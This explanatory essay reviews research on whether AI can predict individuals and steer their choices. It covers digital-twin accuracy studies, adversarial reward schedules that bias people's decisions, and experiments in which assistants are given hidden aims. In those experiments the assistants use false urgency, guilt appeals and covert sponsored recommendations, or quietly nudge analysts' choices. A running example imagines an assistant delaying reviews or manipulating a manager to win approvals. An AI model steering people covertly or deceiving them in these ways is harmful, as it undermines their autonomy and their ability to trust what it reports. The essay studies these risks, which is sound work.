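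Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* whether researchers could use digital twins to recruit fewer human participants. They looked at 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, each comparing two versions of a task. The twins would help if they could predict which people answer unusually high or low compared with others who saw the same version. The median correlation for these predictions was 0.028.

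One of these experiments describes the same choice either as a gain or as a loss, which changes what many people prefer. The change in wording had an effect of 0.76 standard deviations on people and 0.94 on their twins, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But the correlation between individuals and their twins was 0.003. The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26, and in that experiment the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Even a correlation of 0.26 would help a study at most as much as adding about 7% more participants.

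Those twins learned about people from questionnaires, whereas Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used Facebook posts, which are closer to what a company might hold. GPT-4 and three open models read a user's posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. Their predictions weren't consistently better than those based on general population tendencies or those the models made without any posts. More text didn't reliably reduce the errors, and the predictions were weakest for people with very high or very low scores, whom a forecaster would most want to identify. When GPT-4 received a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, its answers mostly matched them, so it was much better at portraying a given personality than at inferring one from posts. All four models are old, so newer ones may do better.

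### Groups are easier to predict

Language models are much better at predicting how groups answer than how individuals do. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether AI systems could predict the direction in which two groups' opinions differ. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%, and a smaller purpose-built system that runs on a laptop scored 84.3%. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%. A prediction of no difference counts as half right, so a system that always predicted no difference would score 50%.

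The models also came close to the actual distribution of answers. For Claude Opus 5.5's predicted distribution to match the real one, about 6% of the answers would have to change in the opinion surveys and about 3% in a set of new questions.

An AI system that plans an advertising campaign or a policy announcement may need only forecasts about groups. But the argument about AI concerns individuals, and a good forecast for software managers in general is of little use in predicting what a particular manager will do.

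### Familiar questions and new ones

Forecasts about individuals get better when the forecaster has seen the person answer similar questions. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict how young smokers rated short messages meant to help them quit. Each of the 301 smokers had rated ten messages on a five-point scale. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast, saw seven of a smoker's ratings and predicted the other three. At best, they predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smokers were rating. Without the seven ratings, no model was right more than 39% of the time.

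Seven ratings made more difference here than hundreds of questionnaire answers did in the other studies. But Han and colleagues compared the AI with simple statistical methods that, although trained on those ratings, made each prediction only from facts such as the smoker's age and daily number of cigarettes. Some smokers may just give high ratings to everything, and averaging their earlier ratings would detect that without AI.

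Park and colleagues' results look much better than Ahn and colleagues' for a similar reason. Park and colleagues' best twins closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as the people themselves did when retested. The survey covered politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and people's views on these subjects tend to go together. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped closely with the twins' information, but knowing someone's opinion on abortion still helps a lot to predict their opinion on prayer in schools.

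Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the question-specific part that the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, it made up 0.4%, although people's answers to them were nearly as stable.

Models trained on human data still predict people better in familiar situations than in new ones. One fine-tuned model that Ahn and colleagues tested explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 studies it was trained on, but 0.7% in 40 new studies. GPT-4o-mini without this training explained 1.8% in the new studies.

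The manager's approval log is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a detailed personality profile, as long as her next decision resembles the earlier ones. In lottery choices, too, people's past choices predicted their later ones somewhat better than their written instructions did. A decision the manager has never faced, such as whether to report her own company to a regulator, is more like the 29 other questions.

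### Twins that are too sensible

Digital twins are bad at reproducing the inconsistencies that are supposed to make people predictable to AI. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the Twin-2K-500 tests with several open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. The models' overall accuracy was 67.8% to 72.0%, no better than GPT-4.1-mini's. Most correlations with individual people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random.

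The models' mistakes mostly made people look more rational than they are. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which usually influences their estimate. The twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54, whichever number they saw first. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that is safer than going without it, because they would rather do nothing than cause harm. Twins built on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Most models reproduced five to seven of the 16 biases and similar effects in the tests. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this weakness may be shrinking.

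A twin like this would have trouble predicting a manager who returns a release in March and approves the same one in June. It would tend to predict a consistent policy, strict or lenient, and would be wrong in one of the two months. An AI that looked up her record instead of simulating her reasoning would not make that mistake.

### Choices that cost something

Nearly all the results so far concern answers to questionnaires, where people have nothing at stake. A digital twin that predicted every such answer perfectly might still mispredict what people do, because they often act differently from how they say they will.

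Park and colleagues also tested choices with real money, in five games that economists use to study generosity, trust and cooperation. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. The twins' average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Using the participants' own choices from two weeks earlier as the forecast gave an error of 0.21, so the choices were partly predictable, but a two-hour interview and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't help predict them. The twins also stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most money.

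These games were artificial and had small stakes. People may be easier to predict when a decision matters to them and they face it often. Still, the extra information did not improve the twins' predictions of how people would choose with money, even though the same twins predicted attitudes well. This is a reason not to assume that a twin that predicts survey answers well will also predict behaviour well.

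### Predicting how a life turns out

Life outcomes are even less like questionnaire answers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American families would be doing when a child was 15. They had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected from birth to age nine. The best models explained only about 20% of the variance in the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 5% for four other outcomes, such as whether the family had been evicted. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

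Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. They concluded in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks like this, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. The data didn't capture everything that had shaped a child's life up to that point, or anything that happened after data collection ended.

The teams in the challenge worked before today's language models existed. A better model might find more in the same 13,000 variables, but the teams' small improvement over a model with four variables suggests that finding complicated patterns was not the main difficulty. The teams were also forecasting six years ahead, whereas an AI trying to influence the manager's next approval would only need to forecast a few days ahead and could update its forecast as events unfolded.

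### How much could a stronger system gain?

The table gives rough estimates of typical forecast errors, on a scale from 0 to 100, based on the Twin-2K-500 results. The estimates assume that each forecast has been rescaled to make its errors as small as possible.

| Forecast based on | Variance in deviations explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The average answer to the question | 0% | 26 points |
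| A twin using GPT-4.1-mini | 5% | 25 points |
| A regression on the same records | 15% | 24 points |
| The person's own answer about a month earlier | 37% | 21 points |
| Everything that is stable about the person | 61% | 16 points |

The twin predicted less accurately than the regression, a simple statistical method, mostly because of flaws in the model behind the twin. Both had the same records of the person. The regression was also fitted to other participants' answers to the question, so the comparison isn't quite even, but it shows that the records contained more useful information than the twin used.

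*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure with film ratings. GPT-4.1-mini saw how each of 500 people had rated some films and predicted their ratings of others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. The correlation rose to 0.406 when the prompt also included the person's ratings of the other films in the test.

Fan and colleagues then calculated how the twins' ratings of one film were related to their ratings of the others, and applied that relationship to each person's real ratings of the other films. This raised the correlation to 0.516 without using anyone's real rating of the film being predicted. The model had captured which films appeal to the same people, but it used this information poorly when predicting an individual's ratings directly.

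Rearranging the data can also improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced a long survey transcript with a short description of the person and rules for using it, both learned for the task. GPT-5.4-nano's exact accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

Missing data probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 61%. Those 46 percentage points reflect lasting differences between people that neither method found in records of 500 questions. The methods may also have missed patterns in the data, since a regression finds only simple ones and a stronger system might find others. But no system can infer someone's opinion of a product from records that have no bearing on it. Relevant new information does help. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026),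 digital twins running on GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of marketing material better when they had a fuller description of the person.

Newer models have not clearly done better on the same data. In the 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 at its default settings explained 3.1% of the variance in deviations, GPT-5 explained 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, and Centaur at most 0.2%. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, on questions about American party politics, where knowing a person's party should help a lot. The newer models were better in some respects, but not reliably better at the kind of prediction that would let researchers recruit fewer people. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.8% of the answers right, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 69.0% with the same information. After training on other participants' answers, the smaller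 model got 75.2% right, more than Claude Opus 5.5.

The remaining 16 points of error are noise, which sets the limit on accuracy. Using a person's earlier answer to predict her next one produces a larger error, because the earlier answer contains noise too. AI could therefore do better than human retest scores, since a system that knew someone's stable views exactly would avoid that extra noise.

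Some of the noise might be predictable with other data. Ahn and colleagues count as noise anything that changed between two occasions about four weeks apart, such as how well the person had slept or what they had just read. A questionnaire from last month can't contain those things, but a phone or a work calendar might. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of live record, but an assistant that scheduled the manager's reviews and read her email would have one.

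## Does a predictive model of a person make it possible to steer their choices?

An assistant that schedules the manager's reviews and reads her email might predict her next approval quite well. To steer her, it would also need to predict how she would respond to its own actions, and her record may not show that.

Suppose she approves 95% of the releases that reach her on the last day, and the assistant starts holding every release back until then. In the past, releases may have been late because engineers spent extra weeks fixing them, which gave her a good reason to sign. The releases the assistant delays haven't had that work. In computer scientists' notation, the log gives P(approve | late), her chance of approving a release that happens to be late, but predicting the effect of the assistant's delays requires P(approve | do(late)), her chance of approving a release that someone makes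 late.

She may also change her behaviour in response, for example by asking for earlier drafts once she notices that everything now arrives on the last day. The economist Robert Lucas made the same point about government policy in 1976. He argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change how they decide when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

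The assistant could find out by delaying a few releases at random and comparing her decisions, which an outside analyst with read-only access can't do. Without such a test, a forecast depends on past patterns carrying over to the new situation. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) studies this problem with 87,000 decisions by 245 people, each of whom played against six of 12 automated experts. It tries to predict how people would choose against experts missing from the training data. Adding simulated players to the human data made the predictions more robust, but the game stayed the same.

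### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast can also influence behaviour directly, if people see it or someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. Suppose the company shows the manager a forecast f of the chance that she will approve a release, and she tends to go along with it, so her actual chance of approving is 0.1 + 0.8f.

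If the displayed forecast starts at 0.9, she approves 82% of the time. The developers retrain the forecast on the new data and display 0.82, and she now approves about 76% of the time. After enough rounds, the forecast settles at 0.5, and she approves half the releases. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it matches what happens once people have reacted to it. They also work out when retraining will reach such a point. It does here because any change in the forecast changes her approval rate by a smaller amount.

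But 0.5 is the worst forecast the company could display. A common way to score a forecast is to count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. At 0.5, the average score is 0.25. If the company displayed 1 instead, she would approve 90% of the time and the average would be 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can end at the worst possible forecast. A system rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do better by pushing her firmly towards one answer, even if nobody intended it to steer her.

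A good forecasting record doesn't establish whether the forecaster only foresaw the manager's choices or partly caused them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from what happened.

### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) made the best-known attempt to steer people's choices with a predictive model, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In their main experiment, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and a smiley or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a reward. The system, which they call the adversary, had to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it set whether each square would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to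 each square over the 100 choices. If the square a person didn't choose had a reward, she lost that reward and never learned about it.

They first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to imitate people. The network received a person's last choice and its result, updated its memory, and gave a probability for the next choice. The training data came from 484 people who had done the same task with no adversary. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had earlier used such networks to model the choices of people with and without depression.

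Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against the imitation. The adversary had access to the imitation's memory and got a point whenever the imitation chose the target. Training on real people would have taken far too long, but the imitation could play any number of games. By the end, the imitation chose the target 76.4% of the time.

They then tested the adversary on 157 new people. People now made the choices, and the imitation tracked those choices and their results to give the adversary an up-to-date summary of each person's experience. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no reason to favour either square.

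Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the drop from 76.4% to 70% may reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people they tested. They also describe a more general risk called extrapolation error. The imitation learned from people who faced ordinary rewards, so it may be wrong about how people respond to the unusual sequences of rewards the adversary creates. They kept the network small to limit this problem, and suggest retraining it on data from people who have faced the adversary.

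### How the adversary hid half the rewards

In simulations, the adversary usually started with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person was choosing the target regularly, it placed the other square's rewards on turns when she was unlikely to choose that square. If she chose the target nine times out of ten, she would find on average only two of 20 rewards placed on the other square. The adversary also rewarded only some of her target choices, which kept her interested and saved rewards for later. If she started choosing the other square more, it briefly rewarded target choices more often.

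The adversary also adapted to people who liked to alternate. When the imitation chose the other square and got nothing, it tended to go back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put the other square's reward on that turn.

The squares offered the same number of rewards, and the researchers had picked the target square before the experiment started. Anyone who looked only at the choices would conclude that most of these people preferred the target. They did, in the sense that they acted on that preference, but the adversary had created it.

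The system did all this without explicitly representing people's motives. The network that imitated people had ten units and predicted only their next choice. There was also little motive to discover, since everyone's task was to collect rewards. The adversary exploited how people learn from rewards, and most of that is common to many people. The experiment shows that an AI can steer people without identifying their motives, but it does not support the idea that their contradictions make them vulnerable.

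The adversary needed a good model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the rate was only 58.1% against the imitation of humans. The adversary trained for humans got an imitation of Q-learning to choose the target 55.2% of the time.

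### More mistakes and misplaced trust

In the second experiment, people saw 350 symbols, one after another. They had to press the space bar for the common symbol and do nothing for the rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It trained on a model that imitated 770 people, and then 139 new people did the task with the order it chose. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

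That is about two extra mistakes in 350 attempts. But this adversary received no information about the person, so the increase came entirely from patterns in how people generally behave. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It couldn't put all of them there, because people would probably have stayed alert for such a short stretch.

The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. Two versions of the adversary trained against a model that imitated 232 people who had received random repayments. One version was meant to earn as much as possible, and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

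The selfish version played against 209 people and earned significantly more than random repayments or the fair version did. It paid back generously at first, which made people willing to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. The fair version played against 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either alternative. For instance, if someone invested 10 units, it could return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both players with 20. The same method served opposite goals depending on which reward the designers chose.

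### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, introduced the two-square task for a competition. They invited researchers to design reward schedules that would get people to choose the target, with the same 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. Entrants could use a mathematical model of choice (choice engineering) or psychological rules of thumb (choice architecture). They fixed the whole schedule in advance in the static track, while in the dynamic track a program could respond to each person's choices.

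There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, far too many to test on people. A computer can use a model of the person to search for a good one, but the model has to be right. Dan and Loewenstein showed this in a simulation where a Q-learning program stood in for the person. With a static schedule designed for Q-learning, the program chose the target 64% of the time. A simple rule of thumb, putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last, reached 55%. A static schedule designed for a different model, called CATIE, reached only 53%. Adjusting the rewards after each choice raised the result from 64% to 70% with the right model, but reached only 52% with the wrong one.

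The competition then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person faced one schedule and earned 40 cents plus 1 cent for every reward found. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The winning schedule used CATIE, the model that had done worst in the simulation. CATIE (short for "contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration") combines several tendencies in how people choose. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

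That conclusion appears to cover only the static track. RaCaS, an adaptive algorithm, had the highest score in either track. Its designers describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). It used the psychological rule of thumb that people like to discover patterns and stick with them. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from watching colleagues try earlier schedules and announce that they had figured out the logic.

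RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so there is always a new pattern to discover. If the person tries the other side, the pattern pauses until she returns to the target. RaCaS assigns most of the other side's rewards when she seems committed to the target, or near the end.

The table compares methods on the same task. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report RaCaS's margin over the best static schedule, which implies a figure of roughly 65% for that schedule.

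| Method | Adapts to each choice? | Basis | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from Dezfouli and colleagues, against the imitation | Yes | Neural network | 76.4% |
| Same adversary, with real people | Yes | Neural network | 70% |
| RaCaS | Yes | Rule of thumb | 69.8% |
| Best static schedule | No | CATIE model | About 65% |
| Best static schedule by the designers of RaCaS | No | Rules of thumb | About 64% |

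The last two scores did not differ significantly, so a mathematical model had at most a small advantage over good intuition in the static track. RaCaS had an advantage over both because it could respond to people's choices. The adversary could too, so it is a fairer comparison. RaCaS, a rule that researchers wrote by hand, did about as well as the adversary, a neural network trained on data from hundreds of people, though the comparison is rough because the results came from separate experiments.

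A learned model can do better in other tasks. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped 25 teams of people for ten rounds and then tried to damage their decisions for 15 more. It planned its attacks using a model learned from data with 13 teams and a model based on psychology with the other 12. The attacks planned with the learned model did significantly more damage. Scores with the psychological model also fell below the level predicted from the first ten rounds, but that drop could have been due to chance.

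Steering people in the two-square task cost them only a few cents. People who faced RaCaS found about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those of them who split their choices fairly evenly found 28.

### Could someone detect this kind of steering?

*Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tries to explain how such adversaries work and proposes a way to detect them. The researchers fitted recurrent networks with only four units each to behaviour in the two-option task and the task with rare symbols. Networks this small are easier to analyse. If a network receives the same result repeatedly, its preference moves towards a particular value and stays there. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point, or an attractor if nearby values move towards it.

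In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under normal conditions and +1.11 with an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing an option, the probability settles at 44% normally and 75% with the adversary. People who kept getting no reward from an option would normally drift away from it, but would stay with it under the adversary. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes people's long-run tendencies as well as their individual choices.

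The researchers' proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's activity log, find its fixed point, and flag users whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range. The researchers also claim to predict who is vulnerable before steering begins. The initial fixed point correlated at −0.60 with susceptibility, and the 36% of people who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options.

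This evidence comes from models fitted to two laboratory tasks, and George and colleagues report no data from a real platform. In the laboratory, the researchers know who faced an adversary, but on a platform, a user's behaviour may also change because the content got better or she lost her job. A change alone therefore wouldn't show that someone had covertly steered her. An auditor would also need records from similar users whom nobody was steering, to know what counts as normal.

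The correlation may also reflect measurement error. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, people whose starting value was measured too low by chance would seem to move further up. That alone would produce a negative correlation, even if everyone were equally vulnerable.

### What the laboratory makes easy

The two-square task gave the steering systems nearly ideal conditions. They controlled every reward, and people made 100 almost identical choices in a row for a cent at a time. Nobody warned participants that a program was trying to influence them, and they had little reason to investigate. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, share some of these conditions:

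| | Two-square task | Recommender system | The manager's scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of rewards | Complete | Chooses what people see, but not how much they enjoy it | Controls the timing of reviews |
| Repetition | 100 choices in one sitting | Many small choices, often every day | Occasional decisions about different releases |
| Stakes | 1 cent per reward | Usually small for each choice, though they can add up | The safety of users, and possibly her job |
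| Warning | None | Many people know that software ranks what they see, but not how | She can see that the dates have changed |

Recommender systems resemble the two-square task most closely in their repetition. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* describes these systems as responding to users' small actions in real time and running continuously during everyday use. They also work alongside features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which have no equivalent in the task.

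The experiment differs most from a real platform in its control of rewards. People in the experiment had only two options, and the adversary controlled the rewards for both. A platform can choose when to show someone a good video or send a notification, but it can't stop them from enjoying a walk or a rival app. In the model from Kleinberg and colleagues, users quit once a feed becomes so tempting that opening it is no longer worthwhile, which limits how far a platform can push them.

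In other ways, a large platform has an easier job than the adversary did. It doesn't have to give every option the same number of rewards. It can also try different feeds on millions of users and measure how they respond, so it may not need a model that imitates them. That would avoid extrapolation error, because the data would come from real people's responses to those feeds.

These effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of nudges, which are small changes to how people see their options. After correcting for journals' tendency to favor positive results, the analysis estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The nudges were mostly simple and didn't adapt to each person, so better systems might have larger effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues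 think RaCaS could be improved, though they accept that it may be less effective in real life.

Reward schedules would be a clumsy way to steer the manager. The adversary in the two-square task used a run of early rewards to establish a habit, then had dozens more choices to exploit it. The manager may decide on only a few releases a year, with time to think and consult colleagues before each one. An assistant trained to get releases out on time would probably do better by moving a review closer to the deadline or by persuading her to sign.

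## Do conversational AI systems manipulate people, and does knowing the person help them?

The scheduling assistant would need only a conversation to persuade the manager to sign. Pointing out that the open finding affects a feature nobody has switched on yet, which she can check, would be persuasion. If it falsely told her that a competitor was launching tomorrow, or played on her guilt about the engineers' lost weekends, it would be manipulating her. It could also argue honestly for signing without mentioning that its developers reward it for on-time releases. Definitions differ on whether that would be manipulation.

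Researchers have tested each of these approaches since 2025. Their main results are hard to compare because some studies measured the AI against a helpful assistant, some against written arguments and others against human experts.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of manipulation, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine financial problems, such as choosing a product, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that didn't exist and, for conflicts, withdrawing and blaming oneself.

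Participants rated the options, talked to one of three randomly assigned AI assistants, and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to benefit the user, the second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus strategies |
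|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues' abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, which would shrink the difference from 33 points to about 27, still a large effect. No group faced the problems without an AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the other two groups didn't get. The choices were also hypothetical, and a person spending her own money might check whether a product exists.

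The psychological strategies made no clear difference to people's choices. They may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. Among people who discussed financial problems, 28.9% of those using the assistant with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those using the assistant that had only the hidden aim. Most people still found both assistants helpful. The assistant with strategies tried to please users more often than it lied to them. In conversations about emotional problems, 45.8% of its responses tried to make the user feel good, and 1.9% contained fabricated information.

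### What manipulative tactics add

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured manipulative tactics separately from their results. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with one-sided arguments, while the rest discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Both groups then rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

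Gemini's instructions always included a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of the conversations, they also called for specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they barred it from deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't.

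On public policy, using these tactics more than three times as often did not help significantly. Both versions of Gemini beat the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition. On investments, both versions beat the cards on three of the four measures, and the tactics helped significantly only in strengthening views people already held. On health, the tactics helped reverse people's views. The version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them, possibly because participants found Gemini repetitive on that topic.

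Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups or making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

The experiments therefore show that Gemini influenced people, but not how much of that influence was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues count everyone who moved towards Gemini's goal, including those who had heard a good argument. In the policy conversations, more than 90% of responses from the version given only a goal contained none of the eight tactics.

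Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An AI that had learned what works on British participants could therefore be wrong about Indian ones.

### Facts against champion debaters

Arguments and facts can have large effects without any of those tactics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models, instructed to persuade people by giving them information, with skilled humans competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

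The table shows how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
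| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. The best of the humans in the first two experiments managed an estimated 9.9 points.

That best performer was a debater who had received coaching. After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on people rose by 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

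Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI's speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI also had to take about a minute and a half to send about 55 words, it tied with the coached debaters, so under those limits it was no better than they were at choosing what to write. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

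The AI's normal advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate.

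Few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. If each true claim adds a little to the case, a long list is still persuasion rather than manipulation. But people may also treat the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, and an AI that padded its list for that purpose would be exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The false claims are easier to classify, because El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, even if the model didn't know the claims were false.

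In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what donations achieve. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

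A company could use the same skill for covert selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the Princeton researchers Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had an AI shopping assistant help people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which some titles were "sponsored". In one version, they instructed the assistant to steer people towards sponsored books, never disclose this and avoid detection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases. If a buyer asks for a good thriller and the assistant argues well for a sponsored one, everything it says about the book may be true. But it hides how it picked the book, which she would probably want to know before trusting the recommendation.

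### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published an experiment on hidden leanings in professional work. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to count, and each choice had two reasonable options.

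For each choice, a coin toss that the analysts didn't know about decided which option the assistant would favour. The assistant had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. Without any influence, the analysts' choices should have matched the coin about half the time, but they matched it 86% of the time. An assistant that fully determined 72% of the choices and had no effect on the rest would produce the same figure, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the match rate ranged from 81% for which farms to count to 92% for how to measure productivity.

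Some analysts had stated a preference before the assistant made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the assistant disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. This shows that the assistant changed existing opinions as well as supplying opinions to people who had none.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the assistant favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the assistant leaned the other way. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the difference was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which accounted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had a numerical target for productivity, which left less room for argument, but the assistant had already influenced the choices that produced their numbers.

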